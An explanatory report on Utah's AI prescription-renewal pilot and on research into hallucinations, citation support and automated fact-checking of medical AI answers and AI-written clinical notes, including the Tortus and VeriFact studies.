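On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The state refused the next day. The table compares the arguments of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) with those in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

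| The board's objection | The state's reply |
|---|---|
| Each refill needs a clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. | The AI asks about these things, and a licensed physician approves every renewal in phase 1. |
| Patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. | Patients must see a physician, in person or online, at regular intervals. |
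| The state did not consult the board before the launch. | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot beforehand, and the state will involve the board more in future. |
| The state should suspend the pilot pending further discussion. | Phase 1 already meets the standard of care, so the pilot will continue. |

The state's reply is convincing about phase 1, at least if Doctronic's physicians review the cases carefully, but much less convincing about the later phases, when the AI would send renewals to the pharmacy before any physician review. The board objected to AI taking over the renewal decision, and a physician's approval in phase 1 doesn't answer that objection.

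The board compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, but the office points out in its memorandum that clinicians often work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

Delays in renewal can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, though an expired prescription is only one reason people don't. The office acknowledges that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits. The five-month results don't compare patients who used the AI with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, so they can't show whether the pilot prevents more harm than it causes.

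### What a drug list and a dispensing record can't show

The office's own memorandum contains the strongest argument against relying on the formulary. A Surescripts record shows what pharmacies dispensed, but it doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a pregnancy, or a bad reaction to a single dose. It also may not show that a hospital has stopped a drug, because the old prescription can still look active.

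Suppose a man has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for two years, and last week a hospital told him to stop because his kidneys were failing. Lisinopril is on the list of drugs the AI may renew, his name matches the bottle, and the bottle matches the dispensing record. A renewal would be valid and match his last prescription, but it would be wrong for him. The AI would find out only if it asked the right question and he remembered what the hospital had told him.

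The office accepts that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain each patient's health record or to arrange a free online appointment. It rejected the requirement because this would restrict access for people whose records Doctronic can't retrieve and who don't want an appointment. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

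Instead, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or book the appointment, and ask those who decline why. The slides for the medical board list better requirements for health records among the pilot's improvements, but give no details.

The office justifies the softer rule by arguing that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its memorandum, which mentions kidney tests for people taking metformin and liver tests for people taking statins. The formulary includes metformin and five statins. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust according to blood tests.

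### Flecainide and blood thinners

The memorandum also proposes new rules for several drugs that had worried members of the medical and pharmacy boards.

| Drug | Proposal of May 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list | Yes |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and medical procedures before each refill; require laboratory results and regular physician visits | Not confirmed |
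| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew short, tapering courses automatically; require physician visits for long-term prednisone | Not confirmed |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test and a physician visit | Not confirmed |

Flecainide can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, so removing it makes sense. In its account of the contract changes, the office mentions flecainide, butalbital and the new rule for phase 2, but not the screening for blood thinners. The slides for the board refer to a "clarification of process on certain drugs", which may include that screening.

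Under the proposed screening, the AI would have to ask specifically about unusual bruising, blood in urine or stools, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. A "yes" to any of these questions would send the case to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that.

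This turns part of the soft assessment into a hard rule, though the rule still depends on honest and well-informed answers. The requirement for current laboratory results doesn't depend on such answers. But the proposal doesn't name ticagrelor, another listed drug that prevents clots and increases the risk of bleeding.

### The pilot in late 2026 and its successors

In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but in August the pilot was still in phase 1. The agreement's first term ended in October. The office had to decide separately whether to continue the pilot, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* do not mention a decision. The office has also started an independent review of Doctronic's data. Until the results are out, the agreement rates depend on the judgement of the company's own physicians.

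It is also uncertain how federal rules apply. The FDA regulates some AI that directly affects medical decisions, but Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. The company's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

Doctronic hopes to add drugs to the list once the system has proved safe, and Pavelle mentions diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, which include popular weight-loss injections. In the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford University warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Each drug added to a formulary reduces the protection it gives, so it seems reasonable to require a new phase 1 for every addition.

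Utah has approved several similar pilots. One, with Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs that are not controlled substances, such as common antidepressants. Three more followed in October 2026. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and first prescriptions for acne. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that they could eventually provide care without human review.

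The AI in Nolla Health's acne pilot has more authority than Doctronic's, because it can diagnose a patient and choose a new treatment. Its prescribing is correspondingly limited to low-risk creams and other treatments for the skin, and it must never prescribe pills such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The software must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Like Doctronic's checks, these safeguards work only if the software has the right information about the patient.

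Two independent physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first stage. To move on, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no mandatory stops across hundreds of cases. Doctronic's agreement sets no such threshold. Its five-month results would meet the 95% threshold if either physician's approval were enough (97%), but not if only the first physician's judgement counted (91%).

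## Answers restricted to supplied evidence: instructions, retrieval and citations

Utah's drug list limits which prescriptions Doctronic's chatbot may renew, but nobody could list every acceptable answer to a patient's question about side effects. For open questions like this, developers try to restrict the model's answers to evidence instead. The easiest way is to warn the model that the question may contain errors. A more demanding way is to supply documents and tell the model to use only those and cite them.

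### A one-line warning

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested prompt instructions as a safeguard. They gave six models 300 short patient stories (vignettes), each with one invented disease, symptom or test. If a vignette mentioned the nonexistent "Halvern syndrome", for example, a safe answer would point out that the term is unknown. A model that described the syndrome's causes or treatment would be elaborating on the invention.

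The models did this in 66% of cases on average. The highest rate was 83%, according to Medical Economics (2025). The team then added one line to the prompt, reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average fell to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, co-author Eyal Klang says this cut the errors "nearly in half", although the average fell by only a third.

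Changing the temperature gave no significant improvement. This makes sense if the model is most likely to elaborate, because a lower temperature removes only random slips. In medical text, the words "patients with Halvern syndrome" would normally come before facts about the disease, and hardly ever before a remark that it doesn't exist.

The warning makes the model less likely to elaborate on invented details but doesn't prevent it. GPT-4o still elaborated on nearly a quarter of them. The test also can't measure how often the warning leads a model to question real details, because every vignette contained an invented one. A model that flagged every rare disease as possibly false would score very well but be of little use to a specialist.

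False details get into real records, for instance when transcription software makes up a drug. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study, with more than a million prompts, in which nine models could repeat false claims from realistic hospital notes. A hospital could look up each disease and test in a medical vocabulary before sending the question to the model. This would catch an invented disease such as Halvern syndrome, but not a real diagnosis that the patient never had.

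GPT-4o dates from 2024, but Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports a newer test of 20 models, also led by Mount Sinai. Brief safety reminders cut the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The 39% relative reduction is close to the one-third in the older study, although the two tests measured different things, and most of the errors remained in both.

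### Liver injury, with and without records

Many drugs occasionally damage the liver, and the evidence is scattered across labels, case reports and laboratory studies. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate this risk for 47 drugs, 25 of them recent or little known. Each model rated every drug three times under each of two conditions, for a total of 1,410 answers.

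In the "closed-book" condition, the model received only the drug's name and a scale from 0 to 100, and answered from its training. In the "evidence-gated" condition, it also received a packet of titles and abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical articles. Software had sorted these records and counted those with direct evidence about the drug and liver injury. If the count was zero, the prompt instructed the model to abstain or answer "uncertain", and not to treat missing evidence as a sign of low risk. If there was direct evidence, the model could rate the drug but could cite only records in the packet.

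The packet had no direct evidence for 38 of the drugs. Any definite judgement about these drugs counted as unsupported, even if it was true. Abstaining or stating uncertainty did not count against the model.

The researchers also counted how many of 12 older drugs that reference lists link to liver injury had been confidently rated as low risk by a model at least once. A rating counted if the model scored its own confidence at 70 or more out of 100 and the risk at 25 or less. The researchers did not give the models the reference lists.

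| Model | Abstained without evidence, closed-book | Abstained without evidence, gated | Listed drugs confidently rated low risk (of 12), closed-book | Same, gated | Definite rating when direct evidence was supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 100% | 6 | 0 | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100% | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 100% | 12 | 0 | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 100% | 12 | 0 | 96.3% |
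| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 100% | 12 | 1 | 25.9% |

The perfect scores for abstention show that the models followed an instruction, not that any of them noticed a lack of evidence. The software had already counted the records, and the prompt stated what to do when there were none. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this.

In a further test on DeepSeek and Qwen, stronger wording about uncertainty in the closed-book prompt made both models abstain more often, but it didn't eliminate the low-risk ratings for drugs on the reference lists. Supplying the abstracts without the labels that graded them raised abstention substantially, and by more than the stronger wording did. The test with invented diseases showed a similar pattern.

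The closed-book answers were probably less dangerous than the table suggests. The 12 drugs include cetirizine, a common allergy tablet, and metformin, which millions of people take for diabetes. A drug can be on a list of drugs that can injure the liver even if it doesn't often do so. Two experts read 24 of the low-risk answers. One found every rating clinically reasonable, and the other accepted 22 but found three answers too reassuring. One of the three gave the blood pressure drug aliskiren a risk of zero with high confidence. The expert accepted "low risk" but not the certainty.

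Most of these answers were therefore unsupported but defensible. A company that must document its reasons for a safety decision can't use such an answer, even if it is right. But a patient who asks whether an allergy tablet is safe may be worse off if the system doesn't answer.

Restricting the models to supplied evidence also reduced false alarms. For ten low-risk control drugs, DeepSeek and Qwen together gave seven high-risk ratings without the evidence packet, and no model gave any with it. But Qwen became so cautious that it gave a definite rating in only seven of the 27 answers for which the packet contained direct evidence.

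### How an answer can overstate a real record

In the evidence-gated condition, the models cited only records from the packet. Software can enforce this rule by comparing each cited PubMed number with those in the packet. Most of the remaining errors were about how strong the evidence was.

Suppose a case report describes a patient who took drug X together with an antibiotic known to harm the liver, and then developed hepatitis. (The example is invented.) An answer could cite this report for any of the following sentences:

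| Sentence in the answer | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|
| A patient who took X and an antibiotic developed hepatitis. | Yes |
| X may have contributed to one case of hepatitis. | Yes, if the answer also mentions the antibiotic |
| X causes hepatitis. | No |

In all three rows, the PubMed number is real and the subject matches, so they would pass if someone checked only the number or the report's title.

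Shi and colleagues measured something close to this by asking each model to state the grade of the evidence it cited. The stated grade matched the supplied one in 91.2% to 100% of the answers with citations, depending on the model. Gemini had the lowest rate, but it cited records in only 34 answers, three of which had mismatched grades. The prompt included the correct grade, so the models only had to repeat it. A model that had to grade the evidence itself would probably do worse.

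Packets can also be incomplete. When the researchers searched PubMed again, they found direct evidence for five more drugs, bringing the total to 14. The packets had included only 13 of the 31 relevant records. The models abstained on those five drugs, as instructed, but "no direct evidence" would have misled a reader who took it to mean that no such research existed. Four of the five were on the reference lists of drugs that injure the liver. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so full articles and drug labels may contain more evidence.

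### Retrieval, step by step

The liver study fixed its packets in advance. A working product has to find documents for each new question, and this is what retrieval does. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common arrangement, in which software splits the source texts into passages and stores an embedding of each. The whole process usually runs as follows:

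1. The builder chooses a collection, such as guidelines and journal articles, and prepares the passages and their embeddings.
2. The software converts the user's question into an embedding too, or has a model turn it into search terms.
3. It selects the passages closest to the question.
4. It puts them into the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
5. The model writes the answer and the citations, one token at a time.

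A usual measure of closeness in step 3 is the cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d that of a passage. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures whether the texts are about similar things, not whether the passage answers the question. "Hydroxyzine is safe in early pregnancy" and "Hydroxyzine is not safe in early pregnancy" would probably get very similar embeddings.

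Step 5 does not force the answer to match the passages. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that used retrieval. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model can evidently write a claim from memory and then attach a plausible reference to it.

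Even so, retrieval removes some errors almost entirely. In Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), a significant share of the web addresses given by four of the five models led nowhere. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first, did not have this problem. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, which compared models on questions about a birth defect of the penis, found a similar pattern. Its reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a search assistant for clinicians that uses retrieval. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations and five of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no fabricated citations, but 34 of its 40 were vague mentions of guidelines that are hard to check.

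Retrieval can also make false statements rarer. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites results from a system called MedROAD V2, in which mandatory checking by web search cut the hallucination rate from roughly 10% to 3%. The system took three to five times as long to answer, which is reasonable for a drug safety report but perhaps not in an emergency room. The clinical tools that did best in *First, do NOHARM* also used retrieval. When a guideline changes, a developer can replace one document instead of retraining a model.

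### Wrong, missing and outdated documents

Retrieval can fetch a document about a similar but different subject. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) audited a system for rare diseases and found a correct clinical statement attributed to the wrong source, because the system had confused two nerve disorders, CIDP and Guillain-Barré syndrome. They have similar symptoms, but CIDP is a long-term illness and Guillain-Barré develops within days or weeks. The same mix-up could harm a patient if it involved a treatment that suits only one of the two.

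Missing documents, such as the records the liver packets lacked, are harder to notice. An answer that cites four trials that found a benefit but misses six that found none can reach the wrong conclusion even if every citation is accurate.

Old documents remain in a collection unless someone removes them. Some are papers that journals have retracted, often because the data were faulty or fraudulent. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, found that no free AI tool could reliably detect or exclude retracted papers. OpenEvidence handled only two of 13 cases with perfect accuracy. This failure looks avoidable, because PubMed marks retracted papers and software could check for the mark before showing a citation. Outdated guidelines are harder to exclude, since they often carry no such mark and may be the closest match to the question.

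Finally, the model can have the right document and misread it. Measuring that requires a comparison of each claim with its source.

### SourceCheckup: testing each statement

A team at Stanford built a program called SourceCheckup for this comparison. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published the final version. The program works in five steps:

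1. It produces medical questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic and UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
3. A language model splits the answer into individual statements.
4. The software tests whether each web address leads to a page.
5. GPT-4 compares each statement with the pages and decides whether at least one of them supports it.

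For example, the sentence "Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that relieves itching and can cause drowsiness" contains three statements. If the cited page mentions only the first two, the third is unsupported, although it is true. An answer is fully supported only if all its statements are. The scoring is lenient in that a statement counts as supported if any source in the answer supports it.

Between 50% and 90% of the answers from the seven models in the published study were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The 2024 version covered five models and 1,200 questions. Google's Gemini Pro did worst in that version, with only 10% of its answers fully supported. Laypeople's questions were the hardest. GPT-4 with retrieval fully supported only 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions, compared with just over half overall.

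If 30% of statements lacked support and the errors were independent, an answer with five statements would be fully supported 17% of the time (0.7⁵). About 50% of the answers from GPT-4 with retrieval were fully supported, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some of the answers. A product might therefore avoid many unsupported statements by withholding the worst answers, if it could identify them.

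In one of the unsupported claims, GPT-4 with retrieval stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but cited a study that had concluded the opposite. In another, it recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited page discussed only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and need less energy. The 360-joule dose was the long-standing recommendation for monophasic machines, so this claim was probably true but lacked a proper source.

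### How far to trust the checker

Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. A checker can do this even if it is less accurate than every one of the physicians. For example, if three doctors each judge 90% of statements correctly and their errors are independent, any two of them will agree 82% of the time, and the majority will be right 97% of the time. A checker that is right only 85% of the time would then agree with the majority in 83% of cases.

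The result does show that the checker is good enough to compare models. Whether it is good enough to correct answers before a user sees them depends on its errors. Suppose it catches 80% of unsupported statements and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones (again, invented figures). From 100 statements, 30 of them unsupported, it would remove 24 unsupported statements and seven supported ones. The share without support would fall from 30% to 9%. But one of the seven supported statements might be a warning not to combine two drugs, in which case the checker would have caused an omission. A builder could reduce this risk by marking flagged statements instead of deleting them. Hospitals can also use such a checker on clinical notes, with the patient's record as the source.

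SourceCheckup tested models that are now old, but newer results are not clearly better. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,611 health questions to examine the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. An automated checker found that the cited page supported only 47.1% of the statements the checker could score. Support was lower for questions of medium and high complexity. The same checker had found 67% support in an earlier, non-academic evaluation, so the figure depends heavily on the questions and the method.

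Human authors also cite sources that don't support their statements. *Med-V1* (2026) ran another automated checker on 57,000 pairs of statements and sources from clinical guidelines, and the checker rated only 54.2% as strongly or partly supported. Guideline panels are presumably more careful than this suggests, and the checker may have missed support that appeared only in the full article. Either way, 100% is not a realistic standard for comparison. In a separate test in the same paper, GPT-5 and GPT-4o had similar rates of unsupported content in standard citation formats, and both made fewer supported claims than human experts.

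### An existing source, a supporting source and a true claim

Reports on medical AI often use "citation accuracy" for three different things: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. The table shows how a citation can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

| Answer | Source exists? | Source supports the claim? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
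| Sound advice with an invented reference | No | No | Yes |
| 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, citing a page on biphasic ones | Yes | No | Probably |
| Gambling criteria apply equally to everyone, citing a study that found otherwise | Yes | No, it contradicts it | Probably not |
| An exact summary of a retracted trial with faked data | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Software can check the first property with a simple lookup. The second needs a soft check or a careful reader. The third may need all the relevant research and a clinician's judgement. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source should also suit the user's situation. A trial in healthy adults may fully support a claim about a drug but still be a poor guide for a pregnant woman.

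Many published audits cover only the first property. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* checked 45 references and found 11 fully accurate, 19 that existed but contained errors, and 15 that could not be verified. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found 49.34% of references fully correct and rightly calls this an upper bound on reliability, because a correct reference may still be irrelevant to the claim.

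### Search assistants for clinicians

OpenEvidence is the most prominent retrieval product for doctors. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, cites the company's report that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) asked it 150 questions and checked all 4,979 citations for *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

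By the rule of three, the share of fabricated citations is below about 0.06% if the citations are independent. Citations from the same answer may not be independent, so it is safer to say that fewer than 2% of answers to such questions contain a fabricated one. This is strong evidence that the sources exist, but Lotan and colleagues did not test whether they support the claims. The answers averaged 33 citations each, far more than a doctor is likely to open between patients.

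The largest comparison with general models is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026). In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The 620 questions came from real users of OpenEvidence. The score below is the share of accuracy comparisons that a system won minus the share it lost.

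| System | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

All three general models could search the web, so OpenEvidence's lead must come from something other than access to retrieval, such as its choice of documents, its instructions or the form of its answers. Length played some part, because longer answers tended to win on accuracy and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer.

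OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was on source quality. But in the main analysis, the physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they were judging how well sourced the answers seemed. The results were similar for physicians who did see citations, but the median time per comparison was about two minutes, too short to read the papers behind two answers. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the citations support the claims. A separate study, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, found that physicians' satisfaction with AI answers was barely related to the quality of the citations.

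OpenEvidence also emailed the physicians and ran the survey, though an outside statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence also led among physicians who had no account with it, but by a smaller margin. Its lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a public test set.

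Other tests have favoured general models. Feng and colleagues discuss a study in which 12 physicians at one institution rated such models above specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. The questions came from an institution's own version of ChatGPT. In each study, the kind of system whose users had supplied the questions did best, perhaps because people learn what to ask a particular tool. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports a blinded test at several centres. Raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified as a medical device in Europe, so a certificate or a curated library evidently doesn't guarantee better answers.

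A tool's advice may also suit one country better than another. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions and rated about 88% of its answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. The clinicians were also the study's authors, and they gave only 80 ratings. Answers to searches made in the United States matched management guidelines better than answers to searches made elsewhere. For example, a doctor in Kenya could get an accurate summary of an American guideline that recommends a test the local hospital doesn't have.

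Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* suggests two warning signs that a doctor can spot without opening any papers. One is an answer that cites work from 2011 and nothing from the past two years. The other is a confident answer to a question the doctor knows experts disagree on, which probably means the search missed one side of the debate.

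## AI-written clinical notes: checking each statement against the record

AI-written clinical notes draw on private sources. An AI scribe drafts a note from a recorded consultation, while a record summariser condenses notes from days or years of a patient's care. In both cases, a second program can compare the draft with its source one statement at a time, much as SourceCheckup compares answers with web pages.

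### Where false statements enter

A scribe first uses speech recognition to turn the recording into a transcript, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note, usually under set headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor then edits and signs the note. The table gives invented examples of what can go wrong before the doctor sees the note.

| Error | In the consultation | In the draft note |
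|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | "I take hydroxyzine" | Takes hydralazine |
| Wrong attribution | "My sister has diabetes" | Patient has diabetes |
| Invented finding | Nobody listens to the chest | Lungs clear |
| Omission | "I get chest pain on the stairs" | Nothing |

A summariser works from text rather than speech, but the record may be far longer than the model can read at once. The software then has to select some notes or process the record in pieces. If it selects notes, the summary can't include facts found only in the notes it leaves out.

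In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those found them frequent. The AI scribe added drugs, allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. The 47% is a share of staff, so it doesn't show how many notes contained an error.

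### How Tortus counted errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tortus, a London company that sells an AI scribe, had doctors count errors sentence by sentence. All seven authors work at Tortus, so they have an interest in the result, but they also report the changes that made their notes worse.

The team took 25 mock primary care consultations and had GPT-4 write up each one in 18 ways, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors, from a pool of 50, checked each note against its transcript. They labelled a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician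 settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. This fits the finding in *First, do NOHARM* that most severe errors are omissions.

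About 43% of the hallucinations were inventions. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicts the consultation, for example by recording that a patient should stop a drug the doctor wanted to continue. Hallucinations were most common in the plan, which other staff may act on without having heard the conversation.

The notes had 29 sentences on average, so at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination if the errors were independent. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted whole summaries instead of sentences and found hallucinations in 42% of those GPT-4 wrote for 100 real emergency visits. The two results are therefore closer when both are counted per document. Errors in the emergency summaries were mostly fairly harmless, with an average score of 0.57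 on a harm scale that goes up to 7.

### What changing the prompt did

The Tortus team changed its instructions to the model and counted again. Each row below covers 25 notes.

| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extract the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
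| Fixed fields, first attempt | At most 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Fixed fields, final attempt | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The style rules required the model to include important negatives such as "no fever", always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and keep any quantities. A new template let it enter "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status. Omissions fell clearly, but the drop in major hallucinations from four to one could easily be luck. If each of the five errors were equally likely to fall in either version, they would split at least this unevenly 38% of the time.

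Extracting the facts before writing the note made every result worse. This is surprising, since splitting text into single facts works well for checking. An extracted fact may lose its context, such as who said it, and the model then writes the note from the extracted facts alone.

The fall from 61 major omissions to none is far too large to be due to chance. But the team tested its prompts on the same consultations it used to develop them, so the prompts may do worse on new consultations. Even for similar consultations, finding no major omissions in 25 notes means that up to about 11% of notes could plausibly have one.

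In its promotional summary of the paper, the company TORTUS lists a 75% reduction in major hallucinations next to "0 major omissions", but no single version achieved both. The version with one major hallucination had ten major omissions, and the version with no major omissions had two major hallucinations. The summary also mentions 450 simulated consultations, but there were 25, each written up 18 times.

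The company adds that CREOLA, the platform the doctors used for labelling, now "runs automatically on every note". An automatic version has to replace the doctors' judgement with software, and the published error counts don't show how accurate that software is.

### VeriFact: split, retrieve, judge

A team at Stanford built a program for this kind of automatic check and published its test data. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe how it compares a text about a patient with that patient's record:

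1. A language model splits the text into single claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. It does the same to every note in the record. The software stores the resulting facts with their embeddings, dates and the type of note they came from.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, 50 in the best version. It searches by meaning and by shared words, and another model then ranks the results.
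4. A language model reads the claim and the retrieved facts and gives a verdict with a short reason. "Supported" means that the record fully backs the claim. "Not Supported" means that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it. "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't mention it.
5. The software reports the share of claims with each verdict and lists the reasons.

This check is not fully reliable, because models split the summaries into statements and judge them. In the test, one model, Llama 3.1 70B, did both and also wrote the summaries, so it could have misread a note the same way when writing a summary and when judging it.

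One of the test summaries describes a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. The summary states that doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes record that he was intubated for a procedure. A busy doctor could easily miss this discrepancy, because the man was being treated for sepsis and so the explanation sounds right.

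### One sentence through the check

An AI summary might contain this invented sentence: "The patient developed an itchy rash after taking amoxicillin and went home on hydroxyzine 25 mg three times a day." The drug names and the dose are valid, so the sentence would pass a check against a drug vocabulary. The table shows how a claim-by-claim check should handle it.

| Claim | Facts in the record | Verdict |
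|---|---|---|
| The patient had an itchy rash. | Monday: itchy rash | Supported |
| The rash began after the patient took amoxicillin. | Monday: rash present for a week. Tuesday: first dose of amoxicillin | Not Supported |
| The patient took hydroxyzine 25 mg three times a day. | Tuesday: nurse gives hydroxyzine 25 mg three times | Supported |
| The patient went home on hydroxyzine. | Thursday: hydroxyzine stopped because of drowsiness. Friday: patient goes home | Not Supported |

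The false claim about amoxicillin could lead other doctors to conclude that the patient is allergic to penicillins and to prescribe less suitable antibiotics for years.

The last verdict depends on which entries the software retrieves. If it finds Tuesday's entry but not Thursday's, the judge may well accept that the patient went home on hydroxyzine. The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting the team tested. Accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most the team's computers could handle. Searching earlier hospital stays as well as the current one also improved accuracy.

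Splitting sentences into separate claims can also introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. From this, VeriFact produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that test cannot show. Checking whole sentences avoids this problem, but the amoxicillin sentence would then get one verdict for four claims, two of them true.

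### How often VeriFact agrees with clinicians

The test used the intensive care records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public American database. For each patient, the team split the doctor's original summary of the hospital stay and an AI-written one into claims and into sentences, producing 13,290 statements in total. Three clinicians judged each statement, and additional physicians settled cases where all three disagreed.

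The work took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, checking a summary with 30 claims would take one clinician more than an hour, so no hospital could check every note by hand.

| AI-written text, split into | Clinicians' agreement with one another | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
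| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for single claims, and suggests that VeriFact beats the average clinician. For single claims, the two are almost equal. As with SourceCheckup, it is also easier to agree with a consensus than with another individual. The version published in *NEJM AI*, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), gives a slightly higher figure of 93.2%.

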